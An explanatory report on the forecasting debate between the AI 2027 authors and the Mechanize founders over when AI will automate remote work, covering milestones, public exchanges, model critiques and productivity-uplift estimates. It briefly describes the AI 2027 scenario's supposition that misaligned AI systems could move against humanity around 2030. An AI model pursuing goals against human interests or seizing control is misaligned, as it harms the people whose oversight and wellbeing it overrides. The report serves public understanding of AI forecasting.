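# The AI 2027 authors and the Mechanize founders on when remote work will be automated

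## Who disagrees, and about what?

Remote work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as programming, bookkeeping, customer support or legal drafting. Forecasters disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do essentially all of it as well as people, and how suddenly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts that AI will take over AI research within a few years and nearly everything else soon after. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from the institute Epoch AI who founded the company Mechanize that same month, expect broad, gradual automation over one to three decades.

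### The people and their organisations

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. His reputation as a forecaster rests on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post presenting the new scenario, the blogger Scott Alexander lists some misses in the old one (such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came) and judges the rest basically right. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he is one of the five *AI 2027* authors. The others are Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean, who specialises in forecasting chip production.

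*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 it becomes good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and it passes the human level around the middle of the year. By early 2028 it reaches superintelligence, far beyond any human. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety, and by about 2029 AI runs most of the economy.

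Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on AI models. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it is now a nonprofit that tracks the chips, money and computing power going into AI, and builds tests of what models can do. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. *AI 2027* relied heavily on Epoch AI's research, so part of the disagreement is over how to interpret the same data.

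Mechanize is a separate organization, and a business. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, published on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave its purpose as "the full automation of the economy". Mechanize sells something narrower, simulated workplaces in which the leading AI companies train their models, starting with software engineering.

Epoch and Mechanize are easily confused because they overlapped when Mechanize launched. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Barnett had already left Epoch by then, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so". Erdil's main statement of the slower view, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), appeared in Epoch's newsletter nine days after the launch. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch does not incubate companies and takes no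 position on whether advancing AI is good for society, a question that divides its staff. Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize, and Marius Hobbhahn, an earlier co-founder of Epoch, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. By September, Google had hired Besiroglu and more than ten engineers into Google DeepMind, its AI division, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a story from Business Insider. Mechanize was expected to carry on under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. This report uses "the Mechanize founders" to mean the three people and their arguments, regardless of who employs them now.

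People within each camp also disagree about timing. Alexander wrote at the launch of *AI 2027* that several of its authors, including himself, expected later dates and slower automation than the story describes. In the other camp, Erdil noted that many colleagues at Epoch expected full automation much sooner than he did.

### What they share and where they part

Compared with most people, the two groups hold similar views. Both expect AI to do all remote work eventually, and both think very fast economic growth may follow. Erdil points out that most people would consider a forecast of about 20 years aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus still thinks AI could take more than a century to transform the economy. In Mechanize's launch statement, Barnett and colleagues put workers' total earnings at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and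 said that automating all that labour would probably lead to explosive growth.

They disagree about the date, in large part because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. In *AI 2027*, AI learns to do AI research well before it can do most other jobs. It then improves itself and can soon do the rest. Erdil, of Mechanize, doubts that research is so much easier to automate than other office work. He expects no great acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, because only then will there be enough new chips, data and investment to sustain one. Without an early acceleration, there is little reason to expect full automation within a few years.

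The two groups also disagree about what should be done. The *AI 2027* authors fear that companies and governments will build systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In their scenario, such a system could move against humanity as early as 2030. They want governments to be able to slow AI development. The Mechanize founders want the benefits of full automation "as soon as possible", and they received angry replies the day they announced this position.

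### The terms of the argument

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. If a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot explains the refund policy, while an agent opens the customer's record, checks the delivery, issues the refund and notes what it did. Remote jobs consist largely of such sequences of actions, which often last days and involve interruptions and unclear instructions. In April 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that models were too unreliable for this work and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails".

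In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An RL environment supplies the task, the simulated workplace and the grader. In a typical Mechanize environment, a model has to add a feature to an existing program. Automatic tests check whether the feature works, and a second AI model uses written criteria to check things the tests miss, such as whether the new code follows the conventions of the old. One engineer needs about a week to make such a task, and most of that time goes into the grader. In the company's example of a grading failure, a model was told to deliver its work to the main branch of a project and delivered it to the main branch of its own copy. The grader looked only at the original and gave the work zero, a score that would teach the model very little about programming.

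All of this uses computing power, or "compute", and the argument depends on what the compute is used for. Training compute goes into making a model, and inference compute goes into running the finished model, for instance to handle that parcel complaint. Researchers use experimental compute to test ideas. To find out whether a new training method helps, they might train two small models, one with it and one without. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses. Whether a million tireless AI researchers would make rapid progress depends partly on how many experiments they had enough compute to run.

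Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number. If a company trains its next model with three times as much computation, and better methods make each unit of computation go twice as far, effective compute has risen sixfold. This measure is convenient for forecasting, but it is a simplification. Erdil, who has worked on several attempts to measure software efficiency, warns that many important improvements help only very large models, so methods that double efficiency at one scale may not do so at another.

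Two measures of ability come up repeatedly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, though it may finish them in minutes. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. At an uplift of 2, a team does two weeks' work in one.

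A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own progress or economic growth, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long that period lasts. The two can vary independently. For example, someone who expects nothing dramatic until 2045 and then a complete transformation within a year has a long timeline and expects a fast takeoff.

The fastest kind of takeoff under discussion is a software-only intelligence explosion, which Erdil calls the "software-only singularity". AI improves its own software, the better software amounts to more and cleverer AI researchers, and they improve the software again, while the stock of chips stays about the same. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.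 If AI does all the research and research effort grows in step with software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1. This simplest version ignores any shortage of compute for experiments. Erdil gave a testable definition, in which progress in AI software becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of AI compute no more than doubles. He put the chance of this happening by 2035 at about 10%.

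Forecasters in this debate usually give median dates. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it gives little indication of how sure the forecaster is. Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance within ten. Counting from 2025, that means a 30% chance before 2035, 20% between 2035 and 2045, and 50% later. The median can also differ from the mode, which is the single most likely year. *AI 2027* took its title from a mode, since Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

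### Milestones

Much confusion comes from attaching dates to different events. The forecasts in this debate use at least five yardsticks.

| Milestone | What would have to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of remote jobs automatable | AI could do 99% of remote jobs as well as the people who hold them | Ability; employers may not have switched yet |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Ability in one occupation |
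| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability across all mental work |
| GDP growth above 5% | Total economic output grows by more than 5% in a year | Effect on the whole economy, physical work included |
| Labour share of income | The share of national income that workers receive as pay, about 60% in the United States, falls steeply | Effect on the whole economy, through pay |

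The first three are about what AI could do, and the last two are about its actual effects on the economy. Those effects may come years later, because firms have to notice that a system works, reorganise around it, resolve legal concerns and find the computing power to run it. "Full automation of remote work" can mean either that AI could do the jobs or that it is doing them, and forecasters do not always make clear which they mean.

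Two people can therefore give the same date and still disagree. Suppose both answer "2035". One means that AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs by then, but expects employers to take another decade to hand them over. The other means that AI will already be doing those jobs, and so expects a far more abrupt change. Similarly, two forecasters can agree on when the Automated Coder will arrive, while one expects TED-AI a year later and the other expects it fifteen years later.

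Forecasts with different dates can also be compatible. The Automated Coder could arrive in 2030 and 5% growth in 2040, since a company could stop needing human programmers long before factories, power stations and hospitals had changed enough to affect national output. Even a single author's estimate can vary widely with the measure used. In Erdil's essay, simply extending the growth in revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, points to full automation of remote work in seven or eight years, while extending the trend in the labour share points to a century or more.

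The camps' forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest when their milestones are compared. Brendan Halstead, a lead author of the AI Futures Project's current forecasting model, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He therefore leaves a 20% chance that even coding will still need people in 2035, while Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would have automated every remote job by that year.

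### Possible dates and expected dates

The forecasts also differ in their assumptions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones would arrive if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any slowdown that a government might impose. For its earlier forecasts, the project's published notes implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

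Erdil instead used revenue to guess what will actually happen. He estimated that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year and asked when the AI industry's revenue might reach that level. Regulation, cautious customers and electricity shortages all hold revenue down, so the revenue trend includes whatever effect they have had so far. He then allowed for growth to slow further, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

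The AI Futures Project also uses revenue, as one of three ways to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The whole calculation is still conditional on full technical speed, so the result is not a forecast of the expected date.

The date by which someone thinks automation will be technically feasible should be no later than the date they expect it to happen. Someone who thinks the Automated Coder will be feasible by 2029, but sees a good chance of a government-imposed pause of several years, could consistently expect it in the early 2030s. Part of any gap between the two camps may therefore be a disagreement about politics, and the AI Futures Project is itself campaigning for policies that would delay automation beyond the dates it considers technically feasible.

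## Where have the two sides argued in public?

Kokotajlo and Erdil first argued about dates at length in November 2023, before *AI 2027* and Mechanize existed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought them together for three hours with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and published the written conversation as *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo was then at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

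Habryka also asked when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy, a question about how far AI would transform the physical economy. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed even more on this. Erdil's median was 2177. Kokotajlo expected human-level AI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within another three years.

### Four years, thirteen or forty

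Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much training compute an AI would need to transform the economy, counts better algorithms as reducing that amount, and predicts when somebody will have enough. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra did. In his view, a model could learn mostly from short tasks, with a little training on long ones at the end, so companies would not have to pay for vast numbers of month-long practice runs. He also thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not far from being able to do an AI engineer's job. He guessed that with AI engineers that thought ten times as fast as people, his own team could go about ten times faster, even if humans still chose the experiments.

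Cotra found this plausible but half as likely, putting the chance at about 25% that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years. By then, she expected, a single training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and progress would slow because more compute would require new chip factories and data centres. Her main technical worry was that models were poor at learning from a few examples. She compared a future AI engineer to a grizzly bear, which is born with a talent for catching salmon. The AI would be superb at coding because its makers had trained it to code, but slow to pick up anything unfamiliar. Cotra thought such a system could still speed up AI research, but only after more tinkering than Kokotajlo allowed for.

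Erdil doubted the model itself. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and find it had captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly accept Cotra's dates. If it had missed something important, he saw no other clear path, so his forecast had a long tail, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300. Erdil acknowledged that his median was essentially the betting odds he would accept on intuition, which gives an opponent little to test.

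They also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil would multiply a forecast by some factor, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to distrust a trend. His example was computer chips, where nobody sees decades of steady improvement and halves the projected rate to be safe.

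Each of them conceded some points. Kokotajlo admitted that he had wrongly assumed at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to advanced AI, and that he had assumed governments would not slow things down by more than a year. Cotra said that Kokotajlo had been more right than she was in 2020 about how such AI would be built and how fast it would come. Erdil accepted that compute-based models deserved a lot of weight.

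Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a quick scenario in six stages. For every stage, each participant estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, would arrive by 2027 if events got that far.

| Stage in Kokotajlo's scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, late 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can also operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
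| 2. A popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions of people treat the agent as a co-worker, and it keeps learning (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does essentially all the research at its own company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

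Erdil complained that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge later whether they had happened. He and Kokotajlo came up with a more specific test over dinner, which Kokotajlo described in a comment beneath the dialogue. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not code, had a list of machine-learning experiments that he could run only with engineers working for him. He expected AI to be able to do the engineers' work within four years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this would probably take more than fifteen. Instead of betting money, they agreed that if it happened within four years Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Events have favoured Kokotajlo, since coding agents in 2026 can build and run many experiments that a researcher has designed.

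### A disagreement inside the slower camp

In March 2025, a month before they founded Mechanize with Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett debated on Epoch AI's podcast when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. They did not specify whether they meant growth in the United States or worldwide. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett said his view was perhaps as far from Erdil's as from that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was talking about AI as able as Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027. Erdil put Kokotajlo's dates close to Amodei's, which would place Barnett about midway between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

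Barnett's median estimate was that the economy would take 20 years or slightly more to reach growth of over 30% a year, because even if a cheap AI could do everything a person can, he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would get that high.

Erdil conceded that two of his forecasts from 2023 had been too conservative. He had guessed that AI might take five years to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but progress in mathematics had been about twice as fast as he expected. He had also thought that a leading AI company might have revenue of around $30 billion a year after a decade, but by March 2025 he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. He considered the revenue error much more important. His median estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job had fallen from 40 years to 30.

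Barnett then asked why Erdil, if every surprise shortened his forecast, didn't expect more surprises and shorten it further now. Erdil replied that he had not revised it often enough to suspect a bias. He added that the abilities most jobs depend on had improved far more slowly than mathematical ability. He gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude playing an old Pokémon game. Claude had been trained on many guides and could probably have told a stuck player how to get out of a certain cave, but it took about 72 hours to get out itself. Barnett had seen similar behaviour from Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which kept rereading the same pages. They agreed about what current models lacked, but their timelines still differed by a factor of two or three.

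### April 2025

*AI 2027* came out at the start of the next month. Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander the same day for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander explained that the scenario concentrates on coding because coding sets off the acceleration. Kokotajlo expected only modest agents at the end of 2025. Asked whether one could organise an office party, he guessed that it could, but unreliably and with some hilarious mistakes.

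Patel objected that optimists had been wrong at every step, and that call-centre workers still had their jobs. Alexander answered that forecasters as a group had expected AGI too late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date had moved from about 2050 to about 2030 in five years. Kokotajlo agreed that plenty of people more optimistic than he was had already been proven wrong. Alexander said that forecasts like theirs usually ended up "totally humiliated".

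Mechanize launched two weeks later and drew a fierce reaction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the replies in *You Better Mechanize*. Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, wrote that automating the whole economy as soon as possible, with no answer to the danger that people would gradually lose influence, was about as wise as rushing to superintelligence with no plan for controlling it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected most people to lose heavily if the new company succeeded. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good would use that work to accelerate AI.

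Part of the anger came from a sense of betrayal, which may or may not have been justified. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Ngo answered that they had benefited from it enough to make the criticism fair. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, did not feel betrayed, because they had never seemed opposed to faster AI progress. Habryka disagreed and quoted a comment by Sevilla about taking AI risks seriously, but Sevilla was not a founder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another researcher on AI risk, defended the company because he preferred automating particular jobs to building general superintelligence. Ngo replied that agents able to handle long, unclear tasks and work with others were among the least specialised products he had ever heard a company pitch.

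Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast at about the same time. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disclosed an investment in Mechanize but pressed them hard. Erdil gave a date of around 2045 for AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu would bring that forward by about five years, or by 20%. He compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since more power mattered but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, finance and law.

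Patel pointed out that reasoning had looked very hard but then needed only a little extra training, so agency might turn out the same way. Besiroglu partly agreed, saying the solution might well look simple in three to five years, but only because of all the work on data, hardware and training that would have come first. Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but did not think this would mean much, since even travel agents spend little time booking flights.

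Mowshowitz thought this last argument missed how jobs disappear. If AI does 90% of the work in an office of ten, one person can do the rest, and the other nine may lose their jobs. He also thought that an AI able to do some of a job's tasks would soon manage most of the others. He did agree with the founders that speeding up useful automation could make sense if superintelligence is far enough away. He took 2045 as their date for superintelligence, although on the podcast they had given it as their date for the automation of remote work.

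Erdil's essay followed within days and named *AI 2027* as an example of the view it opposed. On LessWrong, much of the debate about the essay was over whether he had left out AI workers far faster and smarter than people. One commenter gave a 65% to 70% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, against Erdil's 30%, but thought the two forecasts justified quite similar actions. Another disagreed, arguing that with a median of 20 years instead of 5, there would be much more time for politics to change the outcome, and safety research that has to proceed one step at a time would be more worthwhile.

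### A second look in 2026

The two sides have had few direct exchanges since then. The most informative was in 2026, when Kokotajlo returned to the 2023 dialogue and judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4 of the scenario, a few months late. The main exception was that models still did not learn continually from experience. Another commenter replied that, if so, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil should now, by their own figures, give AGI a 90%, 75% and 30% chance, respectively, of arriving within about two and a half years. The commenter suspected that all three would actually give lower probabilities.

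Erdil's estimate was indeed lower. He said he must have pictured something more impressive when he wrote 30%, and that the vagueness he had complained of had caused this confusion. He also admitted that many of his predictions about the pace of progress had been consistently too pessimistic, and said events had moved about as fast as he would have expected in the fastest 20% to 25% of cases. Kokotajlo conceded that stage 3 might be the better description, and noted that the scenario had been a thought experiment somewhat faster than his median forecast.

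### What each side would count as decisive

Erdil puts great weight on transfer, the ability to carry skills learned in one setting into a very different one. In 2023 Cotra described an AI trained on platform games and puzzle adventures that could play its first shooting game decently after an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her dates. Besiroglu suggested a similar test to Patel, in which an AI would have to finish a newly released game that nobody had yet written about. He also said that revenue of $100 billion a year at OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would.

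Kokotajlo does not think transfer is decisive, because AI companies can train models directly on the work of AI research. He cares about how soon AI can do that work. Cotra had asked Erdil why stage 5, in which AI does the research, took him to 95%. Erdil explained that he had imagined an AI running the entire company. If it could automate the research but not the company's other work, which he did not expect, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. AI could therefore automate AI research, which Kokotajlo expects to set off everything else, and Erdil's forecast could barely change.

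## How do the AI 2027 authors get to an early date?

The *AI 2027* authors estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and then how long the company that builds it will need to reach TED-AI, the top-expert level at which AI could do nearly all remote jobs. They do not make separate forecasts for bookkeeping, customer support and legal drafting.

### From coding to everything else

Lifland explained the reasoning behind the early date in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He divides AI research into coding and research taste. Coding is everything needed to run an experiment, including the infrastructure. Research taste is the judgement needed to choose experiments, interpret their results and set the overall direction.

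The authors expect AI to take over coding first. When they began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to notice their own mistakes, break a problem into parts and change approach when stuck. Companies had done relatively little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough.

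Even if a company's AI could write any program instantly, the company would still have limited computing power for experiments, and somebody would have to choose which ones to run. Lifland recalled that in the authors' current model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times. He expects research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, to run into limits later. In the model, an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same experimental compute.

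Once AI also has better taste than the human researchers, it can do all of AI research, and its discoveries help produce a successor with even better taste. Lifland thinks that if a very fast intelligence explosion happens, most of it will come from this loop. If the returns to software research (*r*) are too low, the loop slows down instead.

The faster research then produces models that are better at everything else. Before the project's August 2026 revision, Lifland's median for the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI was about 1.25 years. His median for the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. His median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were 2032 and 2035. Both forecasts have long tails of late dates, so the three years between these median dates need not match his 1.25-year median for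 the gap.

The AI 2027 authors also expect a fast takeoff if the date is early. If AI can automate coding within a year, that will have taken little extra compute and few new algorithms, so the remaining steps will probably take little as well.

### The 2025 forecast

The original forecast relied on the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The authors extended METR's trend until models could handle long enough tasks to qualify as a "superhuman coder". To reach this milestone, an AI had to be as useful as a company's whole engineering staff would be with 30 copies of every engineer, all working 30 times as fast. The Automated Coder milestone that later replaced it was less demanding.

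Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and a 45% chance that they would grow faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to slower growth. The model also included an assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

For each stage after the superhuman coder, the authors estimated how long people would take to reach it without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. In Lifland's rough example, people would take three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With research going five times as fast, that step would take just over seven months.

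### titotal's objection

In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the forecast's code and objected most to the faster-than-exponential curve. In its median version, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by about the beginning of 2029, regardless of where it starts or how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs.

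A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because much of the forecast's probability was on slower curves, which depended on the starting horizon, but the curve that produced the early dates could hardly have produced late ones.

titotal also found another curve that fitted METR's data equally well with the same number of adjustable parameters. For 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. With only 11 data points, the data could not distinguish between them. Running the model backwards exposed a further problem. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

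Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not come from the model. They paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Lifland admitted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended its general shape. He argued that an AI that was better than people at staying on course should beat them by more as tasks get longer, so at some point no task would be too long for it. He also thought that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires far more new skills than going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks.

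He thought publishing the least bad model available was better than publishing none, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first he said the critique would not move the authors' medians significantly, but he later added that it plausibly would.

The forecast changed. Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a range, and his revised 2025 models gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder. The authors also found a separate error that had made progress look too fast. If AI doubled the speed of research, the old model doubled the speed of software progress and kept it there, as though discoveries never became harder to make. Lifland gave the example of an AI that speeds up research a million times but can barely improve algorithms because they are already close to perfect.

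### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself until it reaches TED-AI and later superintelligence. The model corrects the error about diminishing returns and counts improvements in chips as well as software. It also assumes that compute and research staff will grow more slowly in the 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying both at the present rate. If AI has not automated coding by then, progress slows and the date could be much later.

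Lifland kept the idea that titotal criticized. In the new model, he gives about 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, measured against effective compute, though with a wide range for how strong the effect is. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the point of infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters have a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

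The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the spring of 2026. The forecast still depended on time horizons, and the authors were looking for a better basis for it.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has used time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. Each author chooses a weight for each measure, and the model combines the results.

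Time horizons are the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a ten-year horizon, while another forecaster set it at about six weeks. Perhaps no finite horizon is enough. Revenue is also easy to observe, but it measures coding ability less directly because it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

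The authors give uplift the most weight. An AI that can replace every engineer should also make the engineers who work with it enormously faster, so the threshold is easier to estimate. Uplift also seems to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizon as effective compute increases, so the result depends less on an assumption about how growth departs from an exponential. This partly answers titotal. The authors still assume a curve, but it is less explosive, and anyone can check it against later measurements.

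All three measures gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking and became slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three measures and used the same model of compute and research to convert each one into a date. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs for the full one.

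### Working the simple model

The simple model needs only three numbers: uplift today, how fast it is growing, and the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder. At an uplift of 1, AI makes no difference, so the authors track the amount above 1, or (uplift − 1). They assume that this amount doubles at regular intervals, which gives:

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

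Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The doubling applies to the amount above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. Uplift would be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, so it should be clear well before 2028 whether the forecast is on track.

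The result is much more sensitive to some of these numbers than to others.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | Mid-2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

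Raising the milestone from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about four months, so it matters little that nobody knows the exact threshold. The doubling time of the amount above 1 matters much more, and it would have to lengthen to about two years to delay the Automated Coder to 2035.

The 32 in the last row is the median from the full model, which also lets the doubling time shrink as AI approaches the milestone and allows for changes in the growth of compute and staff. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because the model leaves out that companies can use AI for some coding tasks even where it does them less efficiently than people.

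A reader of the August update questioned whether any speed-up can show that a company no longer needs its programmers. Suppose AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the other 5% at their old speed. The team would be 20 times as fast, and the simple model would count this as an Automated Coder, but the company would finish nothing without its programmers. The full model partly deals with this problem by estimating how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed and placing the milestone where AI can do all of them. That distribution is uncertain, though, and if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, uplift could reach 20 well before the Automated Coder arrives.

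### How much faster are programmers now?

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. The highest figure, about 4x, comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated their productivity with the model compared with using no AI. Their answers varied widely, and the 4x figure is their geometric mean, a kind of average that limits the influence of very high answers.

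The lowest figures come from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each of more than 800 tasks whether they could use AI. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier METR study, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. This time AI cut those ten developers' time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more). It cut the 47 new developers' time by an estimated 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). These savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

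METR believes the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

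Part of the disagreement is about what the productivity numbers measure. In the post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated how much faster a company's employees would have to do everything, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it. Its estimates were 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. Measuring how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives a higher number, because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

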